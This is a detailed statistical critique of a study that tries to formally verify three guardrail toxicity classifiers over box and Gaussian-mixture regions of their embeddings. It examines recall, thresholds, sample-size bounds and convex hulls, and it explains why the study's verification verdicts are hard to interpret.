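A researcher who tries ten cluster sizes and reports the best result will usually report too high a figure. Suppose all ten regions have a true recall of 23%, and the researcher tests each on a separate sample of 100 harmful texts. Chance alone would typically move each result up or down by about 4 points, and the highest would average about 29% or 30%. The inflation is smaller when all ten regions are tested on the same texts, because their results tend to rise and fall together.

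The 28% recall for Llama's multiple boxes is the highest across the cluster sizes that Kezins and colleagues tried. Without a separate tuning set, picking the best cluster size might explain some or all of the 5-point gain over the single box.

With 10,000 harmful records, one could use 8,000 to build the regions, 1,000 to choose among them and 1,000 for the final measurement.

If there are too few texts for a third set, a wider margin can make up for using the test texts to choose among regions. Jin and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, under which the true share is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the measured one. For n = 100 and δ = 5%, the margin is 12 points. To cover ten regions at once, the researcher divides δ by ten, which raises the margin to 16 points. If the measured recall is 28%, the lower bound on the true recall is then only 12%. The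 correction works only if the researcher built all ten regions before looking at the test texts.

The same problem affects thresholds. Kezins and colleagues set their "pessimistic threshold" at the lowest score among the 100 harmful texts used to evaluate the classifier, so recall on those texts is always 100%. A new harmful text from the same source has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below that threshold.

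### New sources, topics and attackers

Even a fresh test set can be too similar to the construction set. For each minority group, Hartvigsen and colleagues collected 20 to 50 hateful example sentences and built each prompt from five of them chosen at random. If Kezins and colleagues drew their records evenly from the 13 groups, each example sentence would appear in about 75 or more of the 9,900 construction records. A held-out record would then consist largely of sentences that had already helped shape the box, so its vector would be more likely to fall inside the box.

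Anglin recommends splitting such data by source, so that all texts from one person go into the same set. For ToxiGen, a researcher could build the region from texts about 12 of the 13 groups, test it on texts about the remaining group, and repeat this for each group.

Shared sources also make confidence intervals too narrow, because ten similar texts provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Anglin corrects for this with the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of texts per source and ρ measures how similar results are within a source. With ten texts from each of ten sources and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 100 texts count as about 53 unrelated ones. A further correction for the small number of sources lowers this to about 40. The interval for a recall of 23% then runs from 13% to 38%.

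Texts from another dataset can differ much more. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, on ToxiGen and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing). The AUC was 0.96 on ToxiGen's test set, but between 0.66 and 0.71 on three sets of human-written texts. Training on ToxiGen had improved the results on all three sets, but they were still far worse than someone who had seen only the 0.96 would have expected.

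A region could lose recall on other data because its boundaries depend on where one dataset's vectors lie. A box built from English insults may contain few insults in another language and few requests for help with fraud. People who try to evade a classifier will also write prompts unlike those in any existing test set.

An UNSAT verdict stays valid in all these settings, but the minimum recall it guarantees depends on the region's recall on the new traffic. The researcher has to measure the region's recall again, using labelled texts from that traffic.

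## The test on three toxicity classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained three guardrail classifiers, built regions from toxic texts for each, and tried to prove that the classifier flags everything in its region. Every attempt with boxes returned SAT. With Gaussian mixtures, they calculated that the classifiers flag between 55% and 100% of the fitted distribution, depending on the model and the threshold. Some of these percentages are hard to reconcile with the same classifiers' results on an ordinary test.

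### Three classifiers and two thresholds

The classifiers are based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Kezins and colleagues retrained all the weights of BERT and GPT-2. For Llama they used LoRA, a method that requires less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. They trained BERT for two passes through the data and the other two models for one. The whole project, including verification, takes about four hours of GPU time, so these are small research models, not guardrails that a company has tuned for its customers.

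The training data came from *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 34,248 prompts and exchanges with chatbots into 12 main categories of hazard, including hate, violence, illegal weapons, privacy and self-harm. The test texts came from ToxiGen, which is entirely about 13 minority groups. According to Hartvigsen and colleagues, 98.2% of its statements contain no swearwords or slurs. The test therefore covers only a small, subtle part of what the classifiers learned to detect.

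The two datasets also treat conversations differently. Ghosh and colleagues' annotators judged each conversation as a whole, and agreed with one another about 74% of the time. Three language models then judged the replies in the conversations that the annotators had marked unsafe. When a reply politely refuses a dangerous request, the conversation can therefore have an "unsafe" label and the reply a "safe" one. Kezins and colleagues don't state which label they used for training. The choice matters because many ToxiGen records in their test combine a hateful prompt with a reply that may or may not be hateful.

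They evaluated each classifier on 100 harmful and 100 benign ToxiGen records and took two thresholds from the results. The "optimal" threshold has the highest Youden's J, and the pessimistic threshold, described earlier, is the lowest score of any harmful record. The optimal and pessimistic thresholds are 0.48 and 0.13 for BERT, and 0.37 and 0.15 for GPT-2. Both are 0.80 for Llama, because its J is highest at the highest threshold that still catches every harmful record.

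Lowering the threshold makes BERT and GPT-2 flag many more benign records. The published precision figures imply that BERT flags 6 of the 100 benign records at 0.48 and 59 at 0.13. GPT-2 flags 25 at its optimal threshold and 83 at the lower one, which would make it useless as a filter. Llama flags 3 benign records.

### How well the regions fit

On GPT-2, the single box had a recall of 83% and a precision (or specificity) of 56%. On Llama, its recall was only 23%, but its precision was 89%. On BERT, its precision was close to 100%. Kezins and colleagues plot BERT's recall but don't give the number in the text. They describe the F1 scores of both small models as relatively balanced.

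Drawing a separate box around each cluster had mixed results. On GPT-2, precision rose to about 65% while recall fell to about 61%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what "precision" means here. J rises from 0.18 to 0.28 if the figures are precision in the usual sense, but falls from 0.39 to 0.26 if they are specificity. On BERT, precision stayed near 100% and recall was always lower than with one box.

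On Llama, recall reached at most 28% and precision dropped to about 64%. If both figures come from the same cluster size, the boxes contain about 16 benign records compared with 3 in the single box, or 36 compared with 11. With 36, they would hold a larger share of the benign records than of the harmful ones. Kezins and colleagues conclude that even small clusters of Llama's harmful vectors have benign ones mixed in. Rotating each box separately must also contribute, because without it the boxes couldn't contain any records that the single box didn't.

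BERT's full-covariance mixtures had nearly perfect precision for any number of components, but their recall fell as Kezins and colleagues added components. This is probably because each component then has fewer records from which to estimate its covariance matrix, so it fits those records too closely. For Llama, the researchers could fit only one full-covariance component, with modest results.

Llama's recall rose as high as 97% with diagonal covariance, which the paper calls impressive. If the density cut-off was set on the construction records, though, it produces a recall of 95% by design. In that case, the 97% shows only that the fit carries over to new texts from the same source, not that the region keeps benign texts out.

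### The verdicts

Kezins and colleagues chose one version of each kind of region to verify and rebuilt it from all 10,000 harmful records. The minimum cluster size was 500 for BERT, 350 for GPT-2 and 25 for Llama. The mixture had one full-covariance component for BERT, three full-covariance components for GPT-2 and three diagonal-covariance components for Llama. "Mixture coverage" in the table is the share of the fitted mixture that the classifier flags.

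| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region recall, one box | in chart only | 83% | 23% |
| Region precision, one box | near 100% | 56% | 89% |
| Region recall, several boxes | lower than one box | about 61% | up to 28% |
| Region precision, several boxes | near 100% | about 65% | about 64% |
| Verdict, one box and several | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| **Optimal threshold** | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
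| Classifier recall | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Classifier precision | 93% | 77% | 97% |
| Mixture coverage | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| **Pessimistic threshold** | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Classifier recall | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier precision | 63% | 55% | 97% |
| Mixture coverage | 100% | 98% | 80% |

The result for the boxes was SAT at both thresholds. With several boxes, one failure makes the overall result SAT, and Kezins and colleagues don't report how many boxes passed. That number, and the share of held-out harmful records inside the boxes that passed, would have shown how much the method can guarantee for these classifiers.

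### What Kezins and colleagues conclude

They conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" and that none offers a strict guarantee over the harmful region. They couldn't show a prompt for any of the counterexamples, because they see no way to turn a single vector back into the text it summarises. Instead, they ran the classifiers on the 10,000 construction records and looked for low scores.

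The lowest score was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below even the pessimistic thresholds. They take these records as evidence that the SAT verdicts reflect real misses and not just empty space in the boxes. For the single box, though, the low scores were enough to establish the verdict without a verifier. They print two of the missed records, one of which has the harmless reply about news articles described earlier. In the other, the reply repeats a stereotype from the prompt about how Chinese people pronounce English, so the record is harmful whether one judges the reply alone or the whole exchange.

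They also conclude that larger models are harder to enclose. Llama separates harmful from benign records best, with an AUC of 0.994 against 0.956 for BERT and 0.823 for GPT-2, but its box has much the lower of the two recall figures they give. They suggest that Llama may be accurate because it spreads harmful texts over a wide area.

Three models are too few to establish this. Llama differs from the other two in size, training method and vector length, and any of these could affect the recall of a box. BERT and GPT-2 are much smaller than Llama, but the precision of their boxes differs by more than 40 points, so size is not the only thing that matters. Comparing several sizes of one model family, all trained the same way, would be a better test.

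Kezins and colleagues limit the guarantees to toxicity and to the classification head. They also acknowledge that boxes fit worse as the number of dimensions grows, and that Llama's vectors have too many dimensions for a mixture with several full-covariance components.

They add that tighter non-convex regions might improve coverage, but that the short exact proof would no longer work. It can still work for some non-convex regions, because a group of separate boxes is non-convex and the proof applies to each box in turn. The harder problem is finding boxes that contain new harmful texts and few benign ones.

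### Why the mixture percentages don't match the tests

At its optimal threshold, BERT flags 86% of the harmful test records (95% Wilson interval 78% to 91%) but only 55% of its mixture. Llama flags 100% of the records (96% to 100%) and 80% of its mixture. Both mixture figures are below the intervals, so the small size of the test is unlikely to explain either gap. GPT-2 flags 85% of the records (77% to 91%) and 90% of its mixture, so its two figures are compatible.

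Kezins and colleagues call BERT's guarantees "uniquely volatile" because coverage drops from 100% to 55% when the threshold rises from 0.13 to 0.48. About 45% of the mixture's probability lies between those two thresholds, but only 14 of the 100 harmful test records do. The volatility may therefore come more from the mixture than from the classifier.

The 100% is rounded, so it is not a complete guarantee. BERT's lowest score on the records used to construct the mixture is 0.070, so at a threshold of 0.13 it misses at least one of them.

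One possible cause of the mismatch is the low-density part of the mixture, which the certificate includes and the fidelity test leaves out. If that part holds 5% of the probability, removing it could change BERT's coverage only to between 53% and 58%, and Llama's to between 79% and 84%.

However, the low-density part may hold much more or less than 5%. In a bell-shaped cloud with hundreds of dimensions, almost all the probability lies in a thin shell where the density varies little compared with its range across the whole cloud. If the real vectors do not form such a cloud, the cut-off can fall on either side of this shell, and the tested region may contain nearly all of the mixture or hardly any of it. Drawing a few thousand random points from the mixture and counting those above the cut-off would show how much the region contains.

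### How a bell curve can mislead

BERT's certificate is the easiest to examine because its mixture has only one component. Fitting such a model usually sets the centre μ to the average of the construction vectors and Σ to their covariance. Then w · μ + b is the average z of the construction records, and wᵀΣw is the variance of their z values. The certificate therefore depends only on the mean and standard deviation of z across the 10,000 records, and it assumes a normal distribution whatever the actual shape.

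The two published percentages nearly determine this curve. On the z scale, the thresholds 0.48 and 0.13 are −0.08 and −1.90. The mean must be about 0.13 standard deviations above −0.08 for 55% of the curve to lie above that point, and at least 2.58 standard deviations above −1.90 for the share above that point to round to 100%. Both conditions hold only if the standard deviation is at most about 0.74 and the mean is between −0.08 and 0.01, so the average z of BERT's harmful construction records is almost exactly at the optimal threshold.

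A group of low scores can pull the average down far enough to explain the whole gap, even if far fewer than half of the records are below the higher threshold. For example, if 86% of the records have a z of 0.3 and the other 14% have a z of −1.75 (scores of 0.57 and 0.15), the mean is 0.013 and the standard deviation is 0.71. A bell curve with these values has 55% of its area above −0.08 and 99.6% above −1.90, which matches both of BERT's published figures, although the classifier flags 86% of the records at the higher threshold. These numbers are invented, and BERT's real scores will be more spread out.

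The diagonal covariance is another possible cause for Llama. In one of the earlier two-coordinate examples, ignoring a correlation raised the variance of z from 0.2 to 2. Llama's threshold of 0.80 is 1.39 on the z scale. If the mean of z were 2.6, a bell curve with the example's true variance of 0.2 would have 99.7% of its area above that threshold, compared with 80% for the diagonal matrix's variance of 2. Kezins and colleagues warn that diagonal covariance may underestimate how widely the vectors spread, but an overestimate along the direction that determines the score would fit Llama's published numbers better.

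Research on other language models gives some reason to expect a poor fit. *Expected Attention* (2025), a paper on reducing language models' memory use, finds that the vectors inside them are roughly bell-shaped apart from a few extreme outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) argues from a simplified model that kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Such outliers would worsen the mixture's fit only if they vary from text to text, because a coordinate that is equally large for every text only shifts the average. Neither paper examines toxicity classifiers, and the certificate depends on the distribution of z, which can be close to a bell curve even when individual coordinates are not.

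The remaining explanation is that the 100 test records differ from the construction records. Chance alone would not produce a large enough difference. If 20% of harmful records scored below 0.80 on Llama, the probability that 100 randomly chosen harmful records would all score at least 0.80 is about 2 in 10 billion. The test records would therefore have to come from an easier part of ToxiGen, and Kezins and colleagues don't describe how they selected the test records.

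### A simple check

Counting how many of the 10,000 construction records score above the threshold would distinguish these explanations. If BERT flags about 86% of them at 0.48, the mixture describes the records poorly, and the 55% is little evidence about the classifier. If BERT flags only about 55%, the mixture estimates the share correctly, and the 100 test records are unusually easy. A figure in between would suggest both problems. Kezins and colleagues must already have had the scores, because they report the lowest one for each classifier.

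The count would also be a better estimate of recall than the certificate. Its margin of error is at most one percentage point with 10,000 randomly chosen records, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A fitted mixture could in principle estimate how often the classifier misses kinds of text too rare to appear in the sample, but those estimates come from the tails of the bell curves, where a poor fit distorts them most.

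Other researchers could easily run this check, since Kezins and colleagues have published their code, but nobody appears to have done so yet. In July 2026, two months after publication, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, had no comments and listed no models that cite the paper. By early October, there still seemed to be no published reply, revision or independent replication.

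## Regions that are too small

Only held-out examples can show that a box is too small, because a box always contains the examples used to draw it. Llama's box had a recall of 23%. If the verifier had returned UNSAT for that box, a developer could truthfully have claimed a proof about infinitely many points, but the proof would have guaranteed a recall of only about 23%.

The invented head from earlier, with weights 1.5 and −2, shows how badly a classifier can perform outside the specified region. The verifier returned UNSAT for the box around prompts A, B and C. Suppose that requests for help with weapons have representations near (−1, 1), well outside this box. There z is about −3 and the score is about 0.05, so the classifier misses all of them. The verifier still returns UNSAT, and its output doesn't show these misses.

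Some harmful prompts fall outside a region even though they closely resemble the examples used to build it, because there were too few examples for the number of dimensions. Others fall outside because they belong to a kind of harm that the examples don't include. Adding more examples of the same kind helps only with the first group.

### How much a box misses by chance

If a new harmful point comes from the same source as the n construction points, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values on a single axis. It falls outside the range of the construction points only if it is the lowest or the highest, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1). This is 20% with nine construction points and 0.02% with 9,900.

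A box in d dimensions has d such ranges, and the new point has to be within all of them. The probability of failing at least once can't be more than the sum of the d separate probabilities, so

expected recall ≥ 1 − 2d/(n + 1)

This floor holds for any distribution, provided that the new point and the construction points are independent draws from the same source and that the builder fixed the axes before looking at the points. If the coordinates are also independent of one another, expected recall is exactly (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d, which is somewhat higher.

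Kezins and colleagues don't state how long their vectors are, so the table is based on assumed lengths of 768 numbers for GPT-2, as in its smallest version, and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. In both cases n is 9,900.

| Model | Assumed dimensions | Floor on expected recall | Expected recall, independent axes | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 84% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 17% | 44% | 23% |

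The first three numerical columns use no information about toxicity or about either model beyond the length of its vectors, yet they predict a steep drop much like the measured one. (A test on 100 records can't distinguish 83% from 84%.)

When a new point falls outside the box in this way, it usually does so on only a few axes. With 4,096 independent axes, the average is about 1.5. The classifier may well classify such a prompt the same way as its neighbours inside the box, but the proof doesn't cover it.

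### Does Llama scatter harmful content?

Kezins and colleagues attribute the drop to Llama's "vast and highly dispersed manifold" of harmful texts. Their recall figures are weak evidence for this, because vectors of these lengths would produce a large drop even if both models organised harmful content equally well.

Spread alone can't lower a box's recall. If every harmful vector were ten times as far from the centre, the box would be ten times as wide on every axis and would contain the same held-out records. The number of directions in which harmful texts vary could matter, though. If Llama's vectors varied in only 500 directions, the other axes would exclude nothing, and recall would be much higher. "Dispersed" could charitably mean that Llama's vectors vary in more of their available directions than GPT-2's do. That may be true, but the recall of one box per model can't establish it.

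Their mixtures are also evidence against the idea that new harmful texts land in unfamiliar places. With diagonal covariance, the region for Llama contained up to 97% of the held-out harmful records. A density cut-off combines all the coordinates, so one slightly extreme value makes little difference, whereas a box excludes a point for a single extreme value. If most new records are ordinary except on one or two axes, we would expect high recall for the mixture and low recall for the box. The box's high precision needs no separate explanation, because a box that leaves out three-quarters of the harmful records for this reason will probably leave out most benign ones too.

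Kezins and colleagues rotate each box to axes computed from the points used to construct it, so the argument about ranks fails. SVD finds directions in which those points happen to vary little, and new points vary more along them. The true recall of a rotated box can therefore be below the calculated floor.

This effect can be very large when d is a sizeable fraction of n. Suppose the vectors formed a round Gaussian cloud. Along the narrowest direction that SVD finds, the standard deviation of the construction points would be about 1 − √(d/n) times the true one, which is 0.72 for 768 dimensions and 0.36 for 4,096. The largest of 9,900 normally distributed values is typically about 3.85 standard deviations from the centre, so in 4,096 dimensions the box would extend only 1.4 true standard deviations along that axis. A new point would fall outside on that axis with a probability of about 17%,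 compared with 0.5% for 768 dimensions and 0.02% for an axis chosen in advance. Many other directions would be nearly as narrow, so a new point in 4,096 dimensions would fall outside on dozens of axes, and recall would be practically zero.

Llama's 23% is well above that, so its vectors can't form such a cloud. The sentences that many ToxiGen records share may also help. But rotation could easily account for the drop from the 44% expected with independent axes to the measured 23%.

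A small experiment would help to separate the explanations. Building GPT-2's box from only 1,856 of the 9,900 records would give it the same ratio of dimensions to examples as Llama's and lower its floor from 84% to 17%. If this box's measured recall falls to about 23%, scattered content is not needed as an explanation. If its recall stays far higher, Llama's harmful vectors are harder to enclose than GPT-2's.

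One could also keep all 9,900 records, choose 768 of Llama's 4,096 coordinates at random and repeat the procedure, including the rotation. A recall near GPT-2's would suggest that dimension is the cause. Drawing Llama's box without rotation, or with axes computed from a separate set of records, would show how much the fitted axes reduce recall.

A larger construction set would provide another check. On fixed axes, doubling the set to 19,800 records raises Llama's floor from 17% to 59%. ToxiGen has roughly 137,000 texts labelled toxic, so the set could be made much larger still. If recall on fixed axes stayed clearly below the floor as n grew, the held-out records could not be a random sample from the same source as the construction records.

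### Rectangles in learning theory

Drawing the smallest box around positive examples is a standard exercise in learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs. In the textbook version, an unknown rectangle contains all the positive points and no negative ones. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of lecture notes, shows that in two dimensions (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough for the smallest rectangle to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 5%, that is 351 examples.

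The smallest rectangle around the positive examples lies inside the unknown one, so it can err only by being too small. Harmful representations don't fill a rectangle, and a box around them can also contain benign texts. But the limit on missed positives still holds, because its proof uses only the positive examples.

*Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification* (Devonport and Arcak, 2019) adapts the result to any number of dimensions. Devonport and Arcak wanted to enclose the states that a machine can reach, and their example is a powered leg brace that helps its wearer stand up. They simulate random movements and draw the smallest box around the states reached.

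Their proof works face by face. A box in d dimensions has 2d faces. At each face, one marks off an outer slice of space that contains a share ε/(2d) of the probability. If at least one construction point lands in every slice, the box reaches into all of them, and whatever it misses lies within the slices. It therefore misses at most ε in total. The probability that a given slice receives none of the n points is (1 − ε/(2d))^n. Adding this up over all the slices, and requiring the sum to be at most δ, leads to

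n ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ)

The leg brace, with 18 dimensions, ε = 5% and δ = 0.1%, requires 7,554 simulated movements. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for measuring how far generative models can be controlled, still uses this theorem as a point of comparison.

To reach a recall of 95% with 95% confidence, a guardrail would need many more examples, about 317,000 in 768 dimensions and nearly 2 million in 4,096.

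The number of examples needed would still grow with the dimension, d, even with a better way of fitting the box. Fitting the smallest box is an instance of the closure algorithm, which returns the smallest permitted region containing all the positive examples. Negative examples don't affect the result, as *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) explains. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the closure algorithm achieves the best possible guarantee, up to constant factors, for families of shapes that include boxes. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to d, without the extra logarithm of d in the formula above. To get high recall from far fewer examples, a builder has to assume something about the data, such as that it varies in only a few directions.

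### The scenario approach

Optimisation researchers reached a sharper result using a different method, the scenario approach. An engineer who can't check a design against every possible condition draws n conditions at random and finds the best design that satisfies all of them. The engineer then needs to know how likely that design is to violate a new condition.

Fitting a box is a problem of this type. The design is the box's 2d lower and upper limits. Each harmful example adds the condition that the box contain it, and the best design has the smallest total width. A violation is a new harmful point outside the box.

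Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove a bound for all convex problems of this kind. For a box with fixed axes, it is

P(missed share > ε) ≤ Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to 2d − 1

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from n. The right-hand side is the probability that an event with chance ε happens fewer than 2d times in n trials. The bound relies on the fact that at most 2d examples determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. If exactly 2d examples always determine the box, the bound is exact and the average missed share is 2d/(n + 1), which matches the floor from the argument about ranks.

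One example is the strip with the smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. Three numbers define the strip, and the theorem shows that it contains at least 99% of the underlying probability with about 99.999% confidence. An earlier bound gave a meaningless confidence of minus 47.4 for the same strip.

The improvement for harmful regions is also large. The table shows how many examples a box with fixed axes needs under each calculation.

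| Requirement | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected recall of at least 95% | 31,000 | 164,000 |
| Recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, scenario bound | 32,000 | 167,000 |
| Recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, face-by-face bound | 317,000 | 1,970,000 |

The first two rows are close because recall varies little between construction sets when there are so many examples. Even so, 164,000 is more than the number of texts labelled toxic in ToxiGen.

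Later work uses the examples that determine the solution to estimate its error. In *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, Campi and Garatti (2023) show that the number of these examples divided by n estimates the probability that a new example would change the solution. *Learning by Compression* (2026) gives a version in which this ratio plus a margin bounds the risk at a chosen confidence level.

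For a box with fixed axes, the determining examples are those that touch a face. A builder can estimate recall by counting them, without any held-out texts. If 2,000 of 9,900 examples touch at least one face, the box probably misses about 20% of new harmful texts from the same source. This works because an example that alone sets a limit would fall outside a box built without it, so the count is the number of examples the box would have missed if each had been left out in turn.

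Neither the count nor the scenario bound applies to the rotated boxes of Kezins and colleagues, because every construction point, even one deep inside the box, influences the directions that SVD finds. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions also has about 8.4 million free angles, while the box itself has 8,192 limits.

### Convex hulls are nearly empty

The convex hull fits the examples more tightly than any box, so its recall is far worse. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull of a realistic dataset. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, which shows that the hull starts to contain new points only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. That is roughly 10¹³ for 100 dimensions and more than 10¹¹²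 for 768. The theorem applies in the limit of large d, so these figures are only rough guides.

They also test real images by taking the 512-number vectors that a trained image network computes, keeping a few randomly chosen coordinates, and counting how many test images fall inside the hull of the training images.

| Dataset (training images) | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
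| MNIST (50,000) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (50,000) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (1 million) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The smallest box around 50,000 training images in 30 fixed dimensions has an expected recall of at least 99.9%, but on CIFAR the hull of the same points contains almost none of the test images. Because a box limits each coordinate separately, it accepts new combinations of familiar values that the hull excludes.

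Harmful texts might lie on a simple, low-dimensional surface within the larger space, but Balestriero and colleagues find that this doesn't help if the surface is curved. Even when their artificial data lay along a single winding curve, the number of examples required grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that classifying images requires going well outside the hull even with only 64 features.

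These experiments use images, and text vectors could behave somewhat differently. Still, the earlier shortcut for hulls looks less attractive, because the proof is easy to obtain but will cover hardly any new prompts in hundreds of dimensions.

### Why more boxes can catch less

Splitting the examples into clusters leaves fewer points to determine each box, while the number of dimensions stays the same. If 9,900 examples are split into five equal clusters, each box has 1,980 points, and the share it can miss by chance is about five times as large.

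| Points in the cluster | Expected recall within the cluster, 768 independent axes |
|---|---|
| 9,900 | 86% |
| 1,980 | 46% |
| 990 | 21% |
| 350 | 1% |

The last row is the smallest cluster that Kezins and colleagues allowed for GPT-2 in the version they verified. Their actual clusters may be much larger, and a point outside its own cluster's box may fall inside a neighbouring one. But the table helps to explain why GPT-2's recall fell from 83% to about 61% when they switched to several boxes. The records that the clustering treated as noise must have lowered recall further.

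Very small clusters have a worse problem. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when there are fewer points than dimensions, their hull lies in a flat slice of the space, and a new point will almost never fall exactly in that slice. The same is true of a rotated box. The smallest cluster allowed for Llama had 25 records, which vary in at most 25 of the 4,096 directions. If the builder keeps all the rotated axes, the box has zero width along at least 4,071 of them, so a new prompt would have to match all of those values exactly to be inside.

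Llama's recall of up to 28% must therefore come from much larger clusters or from software that ignores the zero-width directions, and ignoring them would change the scores. Publishing each cluster's record count and each box's recall would show which explanation is correct.

### Kinds of harm that the examples leave out

The assurance above applies to new prompts from the same source as the examples. It does not extend to requests about weapons or self-harm if the region is built from toxic texts, however many the builder adds, so Kezins and colleagues recommend broadening the construction set. A region can also miss part of a single category. ToxiGen contains few swearwords and slurs, so a region built from it may miss crude abuse.

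A single recall figure can hide the fact that a region misses most or all of some kinds of harmful text. Suppose a region contains 84% of toxic texts, 10% of texts about self-harm and none of those about weapons. The table shows two test sets of 1,000 harmful texts each.

| Kind of harm | Region recall | Texts in test set 1 | Texts in test set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 84% | 800 | 200 |
| Self-harm | 10% | 100 | 400 |
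| Weapons | 0% | 100 | 400 |
| **Overall recall** | | **68%** | **21%** |

The region is the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the 68% might assume that an UNSAT verdict guaranteed reasonable detection of every kind of harm, when for weapons it would guarantee nothing. Researchers should therefore report recall separately for each category, along with the number of texts tested. If they spread 100 harmful texts evenly over the 12 main categories of Aegis2.0, each category would have about eight. Even if none of those eight were inside the region, the true recall could still be about 31%.

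A specification can have a recall of zero for weapons even if the classifier catches requests about weapons. The three classifiers learned from Aegis2.0, which includes illegal weapons, so they may catch such requests reliably.

The position of a missed prompt can help identify why the region missed it. A prompt slightly beyond the limits on one or two axes probably resembles the examples, and a larger construction set would probably extend the region to include it. If most prompts about self-harm are far outside the limits on many axes, the builder needs examples of self-harm.

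Collecting enough examples is hard. Aegis2.0 has 34,248 texts, or about 2,850 per main category even if every text were harmful and belonged to exactly one category. A box fitted to 2,850 examples on 768 fixed axes has an expected recall of at least 46% within its own category. With 4,096 axes, this lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative, but if the axes are independent, the expected recall is about 6%.

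## Regions that are too large

A region that is too large usually fails verification, and the failure is hard to interpret. For example, the classifier flags all four prompts in the box drawn earlier around A, B, C and D, but at τ = 0.7 it fails in a triangle at one corner, which makes up 0.5% of the box's area. Suppose a text's representation lies in that triangle, at (0.45, 0.2), where the score is 0.68.

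This counterexample could mean four different things, and the verifier returns SAT for all of them. If the text is a threat, the classifier has missed something harmful. If it is a newspaper report about a threat, the classifier was right to let it through and the region is wrong. If somebody labelled the report as harmful and added it to the construction set, the label is wrong, and the box may reach that far only because of that label. If no text has a representation anywhere in the triangle, the classifier will never make this mistake in use.

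### Harmless texts inside the box

A classifier must get a SAT result if there is at least one benign text inside the region that it does not flag. The published figures for GPT-2 imply that this happened. Its single box contains 44 or about 65 of the 100 benign test records, depending on whether the reported 56% is specificity or precision. At its optimal threshold, the classifier wrongly flags 25 benign records. If both counts use the same 100 records, the box contains at least 19 benign records that the classifier does not flag.

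Kezins and colleagues don't say outright that the records are the same. But even if they used two separate samples, the 19-point gap between 44% and 25% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so some benign texts would almost certainly be inside the box and unflagged. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since human raters agreed with at least 90% of ToxiGen's benign labels.

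A perfect classifier would also fail on this box, because it would clear all 44 benign records. To pass, a classifier would have to flag at least 44% of benign texts like these. The verdict therefore can't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one.

The table repeats the calculation for the other regions at the optimal thresholds. The first number in each pair is the result if the published percentage is specificity, and the second is the result if it is precision. The rows for several boxes are based on the assumption that the published figures are for the version that Kezins and colleagues verified.

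| Region | Benign records inside | Benign records flagged | Inside and rightly cleared, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one box | 44 or 65 | 25 | 19 or 40 |
| GPT-2, several boxes | 35 or 33 | 25 | 10 or 8 |
| Llama, one box | 11 or 3 | 3 | 8 or 0 |
| Llama, several boxes | 36 or 16 | 3 | 33 or 13 |
| BERT, one box or several | about 0 | 6 | 0 |

The result for GPT-2's several boxes is the least secure, because ten wrong labels would be enough to explain it. The argument fails at GPT-2's pessimistic threshold, because the classifier flags 83 of the 100 benign records there, and those 83 could include every benign record inside the boxes.

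Benign texts get into a region when the network places texts with different meanings close together. For example, Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase one of their robot questions, in which someone who likes chatting to humans asks whether they are talking to one. Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about being human. If that sentence fell inside the region, a classifier that noticed the difference would fail verification, while one that missed it could pass.

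### Why the worst corner is usually empty

BERT's boxes contained almost no benign records, so this explanation doesn't fit its SAT verdicts. The shape of the box may explain them instead. The verifier tests the corner where z is lowest, and a text could reach that corner only by matching, on every axis at once, the most unfavourable value among all the examples.

The corner's distance from the mean score depends on how the classifier's weight is spread over the axes. Suppose 10,000 harmful points follow a Gaussian distribution with d independent axes, each with standard deviation s, and the classifier gives every axis a weight of the same size w. On each axis, the most extreme of 10,000 values is typically about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean. Moving from the mean to the worst corner therefore lowers z by 3.85ws on every axis, or 3.85wsd in total. The standard deviation of z is only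 ws√d, because high and low values on different axes partly cancel out. The corner is therefore about 3.85√d standard deviations below the mean score.

| Axes that share the weight equally | Distance of the worst corner below the mean score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 100 | 39 |
| 768 | 107 |
| 4,096 | 246 |

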